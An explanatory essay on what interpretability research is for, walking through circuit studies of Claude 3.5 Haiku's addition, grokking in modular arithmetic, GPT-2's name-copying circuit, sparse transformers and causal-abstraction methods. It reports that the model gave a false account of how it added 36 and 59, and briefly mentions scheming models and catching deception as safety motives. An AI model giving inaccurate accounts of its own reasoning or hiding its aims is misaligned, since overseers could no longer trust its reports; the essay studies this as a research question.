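# What Interpretability Research Is For: Comprehension, Causal Explanation, Safety, and Shared Understanding Between People and AI

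## What interpretability is, and why its purpose is disputed

Interpretability is the study of what AI models learn and why they behave as they do. Most researchers in the field record a model's outputs, but also measure the numbers it computes on the way to an answer and try to explain the answer from them. The field has grown quickly since about 2020, and people work in it for different reasons. Some want to understand a new kind of object, some want to prevent accidents, and some hope to find patterns that people have missed. These aims require different evidence, so a result that one group counts as a success can look pointless to another.

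### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and filters the numbers to produce a new list. The numbers a layer multiplies by are called weights, and they stay fixed once training ends. The layer's results are called activations. They change with every input, and together the activations of one layer form a vector. The network uses the last vector to compute a probability for each possible next token.

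Engineers choose a model's architecture, its training text and a target, which for a language model is usually to predict the next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of weights a little at a time so that the predictions improve. The engineers don't specify any rules of grammar or arithmetic. If the training text contains sums, weights that get sums right will lower the error, but many arrangements of weights would do that, and the procedure keeps whichever one it happens to reach. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, compares this to biology, where simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms. Someone can know every line of the training code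 without knowing how the trained model works, just as someone can understand natural selection without knowing an animal's anatomy.

Anyone with a copy of a model can print out all its weights and activations, but interpreting them is difficult. A single neuron, which is one number in a vector, typically responds to several unrelated things, probably in part because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that they take to represent one property of the input or of the computation. They also look for circuits, which are subsets of the network's parts and connections that researchers think each carry out one behaviour. Both terms are less precise than they sound, and Lindsey and colleagues concede that their own notion of a feature remains fuzzy.

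A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. In his talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger (2024) gives the example of a probe that identifies the input's language. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, though the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing an activation while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. Ablation removes the activation, and patching replaces it with one from another input. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered Austin. When they suppressed the features for Texas and switched on features for California, it answered Sacramento. Steering uses the same kind of change to push behaviour in a chosen direction. Geiger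 describes a basic method in which researchers run angry texts and calm texts through the model, average the activations for each group, and use the difference between the averages to make the output angrier or calmer.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. To study it, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, a "replacement model", which approximates the original's activations using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then traced how the active features fed into one another and into the output, and drew the result as a graph. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. For arithmetic, they also plotted each feature's activity over 10,000 prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. These plots make it easy to see, for example, that a feature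 is active only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

The graph for 36+59 contains two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together the paths produce 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5, without carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens.

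The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. They computed the graph for this longer exchange and found the same features behind the 95, so the reply was a false account of how the model had added, though a fair one of how people do. Their explanation is that the model learned to produce explanations by imitating those in its training text, while training shaped the adding circuit directly, through whatever reduced the error.

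The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The volumes are numbered by years since 1959, so the correct year is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with its counterpart for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the model uses the feature to work out the final digit. This experiment is better evidence than the graph alone, because the graph describes the replacement model, which only imperfectly matches the original. Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the sum.

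What is still worth finding out about 36+59 depends on why one is asking. Researchers who want to understand models for the sake of understanding would ask why training arrived at two parallel paths, and whether one compact theory covers all of the model's arithmetic. Those who seek causal explanations would ask which features make the model answer 95, and would want to see the answer change as predicted when they alter each one. People who work on safety would go straight to the false reply, and ask whether the same tools could expose a model whose stated reasons hide something dangerous, and whether a cheaper method would do as well. Someone who hopes that people can learn from machines would ask whether it is worth teaching a person to settle the size and the last digit separately. And researchers interested in cognitive alignment, meaning similarity between how a model and a person represent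 and organise the world, would ask how far the model's handling of numbers resembles ours; Lindsey and colleagues note one resemblance, which is that the model, like many people, has memorised the table of one-digit sums. (AI alignment is a different matter: it concerns whether a system's aims and conduct match what people intend.)

### A short history of the dispute

The disagreement predates current language models. In the mid-2010s, most of the models were classifiers that estimated, for example, a patient's risk or a borrower's credit. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called such models interpretable without saying what they meant, and argued that the word covers several distinct ideas. But he found that these ideas share a motive: people ask for an interpretation when the model's formal objective, usually accuracy on test data, leaves out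 something they care about in practice. He sorted these concerns into trust, causality, transfer to new conditions, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

Some of these headings do not clearly justify interpretation. Lipton observed that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model already merits trust and interpretation adds nothing. Transfer is a clearer reason. He cites a model that had learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The data did show this, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that made the prediction true, and testing the model's accuracy on the old data would not have revealed the problem.

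Lipton also distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a prediction without necessarily showing how the model reached it. He argued that people are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, because we may decide by one process and explain by another. The school method that Claude 3.5 Haiku described is a post-hoc explanation. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may end up with ones that are plausible but misleading.

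If "interpretability" has several meanings, researchers need a way to judge explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) thought that existing tests relied on people knowing interpretability when they saw it. They defined it as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, and thought it was needed because people state problems incompletely. For example, no one can list every way a complex system might fail, or fully define scientific knowledge so that a system can optimise for it. They saw no need for explanation where errors do little harm or where long use has already tested the system.

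Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three ways to test explanations. Application-grounded evaluation measures whether an explanation helps real users, such as doctors making diagnoses, do their work better. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with lay people, such as predicting a model's output from the explanation and the input. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores a formal proxy for quality, such as how few parts an explanation has. It makes most sense once experiments with people have validated the proxy.

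A person who believed that the model adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 would predict 95 as reliably as a person who knew about the two paths. As long as the model adds correctly, the results of the prediction task don't show which account is true. The task measures whether an explanation helps its reader. A researcher studying causes wants to know how faithful the explanation is, meaning how closely it matches the computation the model performs. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) credited both Lipton and Doshi-Velez and Kim with trying to clarify the field's definitions and aims, then dealt mostly with how better practice might improve the science, whatever its aim.

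Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, whose circuits project at OpenAI introduced it in 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish the project from work on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output and which many researchers had come to distrust. The programme was new to computer vision, but when it moved to language models in 2021, researchers in natural language processing had already been training probes and studying neurons for years, and had held a popular workshop since 2018. Many of the newcomers came from outside that field, or from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models posed an existential risk which deeper understanding could reduce. Until the middle of 2023 they shared most of their work on blogs and forums, and the older community complained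 that they were reinventing its tools. Earlier researchers had found that, without proper controls, many probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, and Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many of the old criticisms also apply to recent probing work.

"Mechanistic" has four meanings by their count. The narrow technical sense requires evidence about causal mechanisms inside the network, while the broad technical sense includes any inspection of the internals. The narrow cultural sense covers work produced by the mechanistic interpretability community, and the broad cultural sense covers all of interpretability. A probe that detects French is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not the narrow one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a strict definition from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, under which a valid explanation must concern the network itself,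 refer to real entities within it, trace a step-by-step causal chain and yield testable predictions. This definition specifies what an explanation should look like, but not what it should be used for.

In an October 2024 talk, Geiger divided the field into work that helps people predict, control or understand models. He recommended probes for prediction. Steering is one way to control a model, but he pointed out that prompting and fine-tuning are others, and said nobody had yet shown him a case where steering was the better choice. He considers understanding the core of mechanistic work, which to him means showing that a network implements a particular algorithm. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by first adding the initial two. To test this, researchers can run it on 1, 2 and 3 and again on 4, 5 and 6, then replace the activations thought to hold 1 + 2 in the first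 run with those thought to hold 4 + 5 in the second. If the hypothesis is right, the first run's output changes from 6 to 12, and many such swaps would build the case for it. This scheme has no separate place for learning from models or comparing them with people. Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations, so there is still no agreed list of the field's purposes.

The question came up in 2025 at an International Conference on Machine Learning workshop on "actionable" interpretability, meaning results that people can act on. Been Kim, who describes interpretability as bringing what machines know into human understanding, gave the opening talk, and Byron Wallace gave one titled "What (if anything) can interpretability do for healthcare?" At the closing panel, with Fazl Barez, Naomi Saphra, Samuel Marks and Kyle Lo, someone asked how interpretability could win over researchers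 in other fields, who often do not find it useful. By one attendee's account, a panellist answered, half joking, that there was no need to win anyone over, and that people who did not believe in the scientific understanding could go and add more GPUs, the processors used to train models. The audience applauded, and every panellist then acknowledged that the matter was more complicated.

The workshop's discussions fed into *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), which takes the opposing view that understanding alone is not enough and that the field should judge its research by the decisions and improvements it makes possible. According to the checklist in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, the paper behind the guide, a result should beat standard methods such as prompting and further training, hold up when the setting varies, hit its target without damaging other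 abilities, and give its audience an explanation they can use. The study of 36+59 has little to show on the first item, since nobody needs to read activations to get a correct sum from a model. The people who applauded the panellist would presumably still count the study as a success.

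## Understanding for its own sake: complete and elegant accounts of how models work

Some researchers think a good account of how a model works is worth having even if no one finds a use for it. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wrote that neural networks contain something deeply beautiful, which would make them worth studying even if safety were less pressing. He was answering a common complaint that deep learning is scientifically dull because engineers get better results by making models bigger, and elegant ideas often turn out not to matter. Olah compared this beauty to that of living things and likened training to evolution, as Lindsey and colleagues did two years later.

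Olah's comparison with biology also commits him to a claim that could turn out to be false, which is that the same features and circuits recur in different networks. He calls this universality, and the value of studying one network depends on it. In an earlier paper that he quotes, he and his colleagues called their research a "cellular biology of deep learning" and imagined a world in which every species had cells with completely different parts. In that world, it might make little sense to study cells in general. If universality holds strongly, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly fails, they would have to study a few socially important models one by one and hope that these stop changing every year.

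Olah begins the same passage by saying that the goal of the work is safety, but he thinks taste is a good guide for now. Interpretability has no settled framework yet, and he expects researchers who follow their own interests, including aesthetic ones, to collect more useful observations than those who reason backwards from safety goals. He also admits that he is reluctant on aesthetic grounds to have AI systems do the interpreting, and compares this to many people's dislike of the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no human can understand. He would still accept automation if it proved to be the best path.

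Bau (2025) has similarly mixed motives in *In Defense of Curiosity*. He sorts his laboratory's research into catching deception, extending human insight, and asking what thinking is. He considers extending human insight the most important, but wrote the piece to defend asking what thinking is. Until recently, people's only clear example of rational thought was their own. Bau argues that AI supplies a second, which researchers can take apart and inspect at every step of its training.

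Other researchers care less about beauty than completeness, and want to reverse-engineer a model until they can explain all of its behaviour. The best-known model studied this way is a very small network that learned to add.

### A network that adds by turning a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. Transformers are the architecture behind most current language models. Modular addition works like a clock, with the count returning to zero when it reaches a fixed number, here 113. The network soon memorised the 30% of possible number pairs it was trained on but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer almost every pair correctly, a late and sudden improvement that researchers call grokking.

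*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the network's method using a clock, on which a 3-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. The network first turns each number into an angle. Each hour on a clock face is 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, which are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3.

Next it adds the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

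cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°, which is one o'clock. The network doesn't need a separate step to check whether 13 is too large and subtract 12, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point.

Finally, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the angle it has just computed. The correct answer, 1, has no gap and scores 1. Its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1. The correct answer leads by only 0.13, and with 113 numbers on the circle the neighbours would score 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation on several circles, each with a different step size, and adds up the scores. Suppose the clock had a second circle on which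 each hour is worth 150°. The answer 1 would again score 1, but 12 and 2 would score −0.87, which cancels their earlier score. The correct answer would then total 2, and the next highest, 3 and 11, would each total 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five such step sizes, which they call key frequencies.

They checked this account in several ways. The numbers the network used to represent its inputs had sizeable components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The weights from the neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula involving a single frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variation.

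The interventions are stronger evidence. When the researchers replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with values calculated from the formulas, accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by 70%, so the parts the explanation left out had been slightly hurting performance.

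The account also explained the grokking. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they tracked them through training and found that the circuit for adding had formed gradually, well before the network's answers to new pairs improved. The sudden improvement came later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. This shows why comprehension is useful, because an explanation of how the finished network adds also solved a puzzle about how it learned. The researchers did not claim they could predict when such a jump would occur, and they warned that the analysis had taken much manual work on a task solved by a single circuit. They describe the network as fully reverse-engineered, although the formulas do not describe 79 of its neurons well.

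### Leo Gao's argument for full understanding

By late 2025 some researchers had given up on doing the same for larger models. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in December with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. His reasons are practical, but he thinks researchers should pursue full understanding directly and not settle for whatever partial insight solves the problem at hand.

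Gao first compares interpretability to debugging software. A programmer can look for a fault by printing a few values at a time, but each attempt reveals only a little, and the resulting picture may be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect everything, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects understanding mechanisms to help in the same way, especially when a model's behaviour fits several hypotheses, as it might if the model were scheming (hiding its real aims).

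His other reason is that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones. Someone who fixes a program by switching settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. Similarly, researchers who don't know why a safety method works are less likely to notice when a new kind of model undermines it. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that what researchers learn from current models will carry over to new ones, which again depends on Olah's universality.

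Full understanding is a vague target, and Gao proposes two ways to measure progress towards it. To measure feature quality, researchers describe when a feature is active, calculate its activations from the description alone, and substitute these for the real ones. If the description is right, the model should perform as well as before. To measure circuit faithfulness, they check that a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, ideally with causal scrubbing. In this test, they swap any activations that are equivalent under the explanation, and give the supposedly irrelevant parts any value they take on ordinary text. If the explanation is correct, these changes should not harm the model's performance.

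Gao concedes that the strictest measures he and others can think of give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so researchers use weaker measures and try to tighten them over time. He thinks they have too little incentive to do so, because a paper that meets a harder standard may describe a circuit no more impressive than the last one, and he wants the field to give more credit for rigour. The strictest measures can't show that one method is better than another when all of them score zero, so all the progress he reports rests on the weaker measures, which limits his case.

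### From 26 attention heads to nine connections

Gao measures that progress from a circuit described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, finishes a sentence that begins with Mary and John going to a store and stops after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, and the model gave Mary a higher probability than John in 99.3% of the paper's examples. A simple procedure would be enough to find the answer: list the names so far, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

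The researchers looked for this procedure in the model's attention heads, the components that move information from one token's position to another. They worked backwards from the output, replacing the signal along one path at a time with the signal from a sentence with other names. They found 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that John has appeared before, others use this to turn attention away from John, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

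The model also contained parts that nobody would have designed. Some heads copied the name only when the researchers disabled the heads that normally copy it. Others made the correct answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. The account left out the layers between the attention layers, although the model could not do the task when the researchers disabled all but the first of them. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit performed as well as the whole model, included every part the model used, and included nothing superfluous. The circuit did much better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest of these tests.

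A trained network is hard to read partly because almost every component is connected to almost every other. To try to remove this difficulty, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every adjustment. They allowed fewer nonzero weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model has just a few connections, so the model cannot easily spread a concept over many parts of the network.

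To measure the result, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level, then counted the remaining connections. They removed a component by freezing it at its average activation over the training text. At equal overall performance, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense ones. Deleting just the circuit ruined performance on the task.

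One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model has one neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model outputs. The whole circuit has nine connections. Gao and colleagues also examined how the model determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and found that it averages over all the preceding text to estimate how deeply lists are nested. An average gets diluted as text gets longer, so they predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability, which suggests that the flaw is not specific to sparse training.

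In his essay, Gao compares these circuits with the one from 2022. The 2022 circuit needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, whereas the new ones explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The new test is also somewhat stricter, because it freezes unused components at their average over the whole training text, while Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built like those in the task. But Wang and colleagues had to explain an existing model of English, and Gao and colleagues trained new models of code that were designed to be easy to explain. Gao acknowledges this difference and guesses that the method will extend to existing models. The 16-fold reduction is the better evidence, because the models compared had the same tasks and the same overall performance.

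Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable systems. They have tried to connect a sparse model to a dense one, so that changing a readable part of the first changes the behaviour of the second. This worked in two early trials, though more weakly in one. Their circuits also fail causal scrubbing. Many sparse activations carry information in their exact size, so they are not interchangeable, and freezing a component at its average is an easier test than giving it arbitrary values.

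Gao also warned that randomly chosen neurons and connections were much harder to understand than those in the circuits his team had isolated. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. This suggests that the clarity of sparse models extends beyond a few selected tasks, although explaining each weight is not enough to explain what the weights compute together.

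### When elegance is evidence

The elegance of the modular addition result probably counts in its favour. The researchers penalised large weights during training, and without this or a similar constraint the network never moved from memorising to adding. Training therefore favoured economical solutions, which made an economical explanation more likely to be right. The formula also fitted a large amount of data. With only five frequencies, it reproduced 95% of the variation in about 1.4 million numbers, the network's scores for every possible answer to every possible pair of inputs.

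Looking for elegance can also lead researchers to a mechanism they would otherwise miss. Networks learn modular multiplication too, but when earlier researchers analysed them with the mathematics that had worked for addition, every frequency seemed to be involved, and the process looked messier. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of mathematics. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number can be written as a power of one suitable base, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis uses exponents, only a few frequencies remain, and they show that the network multiplies numbers by adding their exponents.

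Zhong and colleagues provide the counterexample. They trained two networks on addition modulo 59, one with normal attention and one whose attention could not vary with the input. Both placed the numbers on circles. The first added angles as on a clock, but the second averaged the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying the nearest line. The researchers call this the pizza algorithm, because the regions around the lines look like slices. Unlike the clock method, it cannot distinguish the sums of pairs whose numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do 2 and 8. The network gets round this by combining several circles.

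Someone who had read about the clock could easily have seen circles in the second network and concluded that it was another clock. The clock formula even explained about 75% of the variation in that network's scores. The picture was beautiful and the fit was fairly good, but only a comparison with the pizza formula, which explained 99%, showed that the clock was the wrong algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies both. That may restore some of the elegance, but the two networks still take different steps.

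Taste also affects which problems researchers choose. Modular addition already had a neat mathematical solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies how networks learn a wider family of operations, remarks that the mathematics behind the modular addition result is elegant but specific to that task. Wang and colleagues say they chose their sentences partly because the task has an interpretable solution, and Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they examined by hand for their apparent simplicity. These are sensible places to start, but if researchers select tasks for having clean answers, finding such answers is little evidence of how often models work that way. In the sparse models, training also imposed much of the simplicity.

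Nanda, who led the modular addition study, has moved towards more practical work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post Bau was replying to, warns that it is easy to do research that makes no real progress. It allows for projects driven by curiosity, but recommends that researchers check their findings on a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for one expected later.

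The defenders also worry that researchers can deceive themselves, but they propose a different remedy. Olah notes that someone who expects an image model to contain a dog-head detector can find apparent evidence of one too early in the network, because detectors for snouts, fur and eyes already predict a dog's head quite well. He recommends working up from small circuits, where claims can become precise enough to settle by mathematical reasoning. Gao's measures serve the same purpose for larger circuits. Both would test an explanation against the network itself, without requiring that it first be useful for something else.

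Bau defends curiosity with a story about glass. In 1600, Venetian glassmakers were grinding lenses for spectacles, a practical use that changed people's lives. A few years later, Galileo pointed a telescope at the sky with no practical purpose and saw moons around Jupiter. The story leaves out the curious people who looked at something and learned nothing. A reader also objected that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, since he had long been thinking about whether the Earth moves and hoped the telescope would help settle the question. Bau agreed and rewrote the paragraph.

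## Causal explanation: finding what makes a model behave as it does

Researchers can change any number inside a neural network, run it again and see what it outputs. Those who want causal explanations think the field should make full use of this. In their view, someone who claims to know why a model gave an answer should be able to predict what it would have answered if a particular part of the computation had gone differently, and should then test that prediction by experiment.

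Geiger considers the opportunity unique. The mathematics he uses relates a detailed causal model to a simpler one, and it developed over the past 10 to 15 years to help people analyse weather and brain data. Even basic experiments on a brain or the weather are expensive and very difficult, whereas an experiment on a neural network takes about as much computation as running the model once more.

### Information a model holds but does not use

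Suppose a probe detects French in a model's activations with 97% accuracy. The model may still not use that information, which could be left over from an earlier step. The probe may also have learned to detect something that tends to accompany French, and a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. Barez and colleagues describe Hewitt and Liang's check for this last problem. Researchers train a second probe on the same activations with random labels, then subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. If the second probe scores 90%, the difference is only 7 points, and most of the real probe's accuracy could come from its own flexibility. A large difference would show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

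To find out, researchers have to interfere with the model. *Steering the Language Axis*, a 2026 study of how a language model settles on the language it writes in, does this with a direction in the activations that separates one language from another. *Steering the Language Axis* ablates the direction with the formula

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

where h is the vector of activations, μ is its average and d is the direction, with length 1. If an input lies at 5 along the direction and the average is 1, the formula subtracts 4 along it and leaves the rest of the vector alone. If the model then loses its hold on the language, it was probably using the direction. A large enough change might disrupt a model wherever it falls, so the study also pushes the activations along random directions, by the same distance as when it steers. With 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be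 nearly at right angles to the one for language.

An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret. The model may hold the same information in two places, or another part may take over, as happened in GPT-2 small when Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that normally copy the name.

### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives the standard form of a rule as

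Xᵢ := fᵢ(Paᵢ, Nᵢ)

where Paᵢ stands for the other variables that directly affect Xᵢ (its "parents") and Nᵢ for random noise. An intervention replaces one rule with another, often just a fixed value, and keeps the remaining rules as they were.

A neural network fits this form easily. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two layers, and Y is the output. There is no noise, so the same input and the same intervention always give the same result. Researchers also know every rule exactly, because the rules are the network's own arithmetic. The network is therefore a complete causal model of itself, but it has far too many variables for anyone to follow. Researchers want a much smaller model that gives the same results when they intervene.

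### Patching

Ablation can push a network into a state that no real input would produce. Patching reduces this risk by taking the replacement value from another run of the same network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that considering only interventions of this sort may be more natural for neural networks. However, a value that is normal in one run can still be out of place in another.

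Take the sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. On the original, "clean" sentence, suppose the model scores Mary 4 points above John, and on a "corrupted" version with other names it shows no preference between the two. Researchers run the corrupted version but copy in the activation of one attention head from the clean run, and Mary's lead rises to 3. The patch has recovered three quarters of the behaviour. In general,

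recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Asiaee sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. This makes the average easier to handle statistically, but it hides cases where a patch backfires or overshoots.

Researchers can apply the same idea to a whole circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is necessary if removing it harms the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while every connection outside it carries activations from a corrupted run. Circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and they typically account for 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

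Path patching, which patches a single connection between two components, locates an effect more precisely, but a large model has too many connections to test by hand. The program ACDC works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose patch changes the score by less than a chosen amount. Its result depends on that amount and on the order in which it tests connections. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effect of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. However, it can miss effects that arise only when several connections change together. All these methods identify parts that matter, but they don't establish what those parts compute.

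### Testing an algorithm

To make a claim about what a network computes, researchers can write down a simple algorithm as a second causal model and check whether the network responds to interventions in the same way. If it does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the method with a network that adds three numbers, the example that Geiger later used in his talk. The proposed algorithm has two rules:

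S := a + b

T := S + c

The researchers will alter the run on the base input, (1, 2, 3), using a value from the run on the source input, (4, 5, 6). Replacing the base run's S of 3 with the source run's S of 9 changes T from 6 to 12.

To do the same in the network, the researchers guess where it holds S, perhaps in its second layer's activations, and replace those activations in the base run with the ones from the source run. This is called an interchange intervention. If the algorithm and the guess are both right, the network will answer 12.

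Unfortunately, 12 is also what several wrong hypotheses predict. Each source number is exactly 3 more than the base number in the same position, so swapping the sum of any two of them gives the same answer. A less regular source input, such as (4, 6, 9), separates the possibilities:

| What the activations carry | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
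| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 10 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Even an answer of 13 would leave some doubt. If the layer held the 4 and the 6 separately and the network added them later, the swap would have the same effect.

The general definition needs two translations. One, written τ, turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns a change to the algorithm into a change to the network. The algorithm is a perfect abstraction if, for every input x and intervention i in question,

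τ(network on x after ω(i)) = algorithm on x after i

In words, changing S in the algorithm gives the same result as making the matching change in the network and translating what comes out.

Trained networks rarely meet this standard perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of input pairs on which the altered network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) treats it as a measure of partial success, where a higher share better justifies reasoning about the algorithm in place of the network.

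### What 85 matches in 100 pairs would establish

Suppose researchers test 100 pairs and the network gives the predicted answer on 85. If the chosen activations had no effect, the network would keep giving the base answer, which would match the prediction only when both inputs had the same S. If there were few such pairs, 85 matches would be strong evidence that the activations carry information about a and b, and that later layers use it much as the algorithm uses S. The same score would be weaker evidence in a task with only two possible answers, where activations with no effect would score about 50% if half the swaps left the correct answer unchanged.

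The sample is also small. Asiaee gives a formula for the margin of error when the researchers have fixed the number of pairs in advance:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of pairs and δ is the accepted risk that the true figure lies outside the margin. For 100 pairs and a 5% risk, the margin is about 14 points, so the true accuracy could be from 71% to 99%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take 738 pairs. Researchers who keep checking the score and stop when they like it need a wider margin. The simplest formula that allows for this gives 26 points at 100 pairs. Asiaee also proposes a method that, in his experiments, reached the same certainty with a tenth to a thirtieth of the tests.

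These margins apply only to the kind of intervention sampled. In one common procedure, researchers choose at random which of the algorithm's variables to swap. If each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped, most of the run stays the same, whereas a 50% chance disturbs the network far more. Asiaee treats the two cases as different claims about the network, so a high score on one does not imply a high score on the other. Similarly, 85 matches on numbers below 10 would not show how the network adds larger numbers.

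The 15 failures deserve as much attention as the matches. If they are scattered, the algorithm may be roughly right and the network imprecise. If they all involve, say, large values of c, the network may use a different method there. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), which Geiger co-wrote, examines the second possibility. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a toy arithmetic task and examined its seventh layer. They assigned inputs to several candidate algorithms, requiring an accuracy of 100, 95, 90 or 80%. At the stricter levels, combining two candidates gave a stronger account of the network than using either alone.

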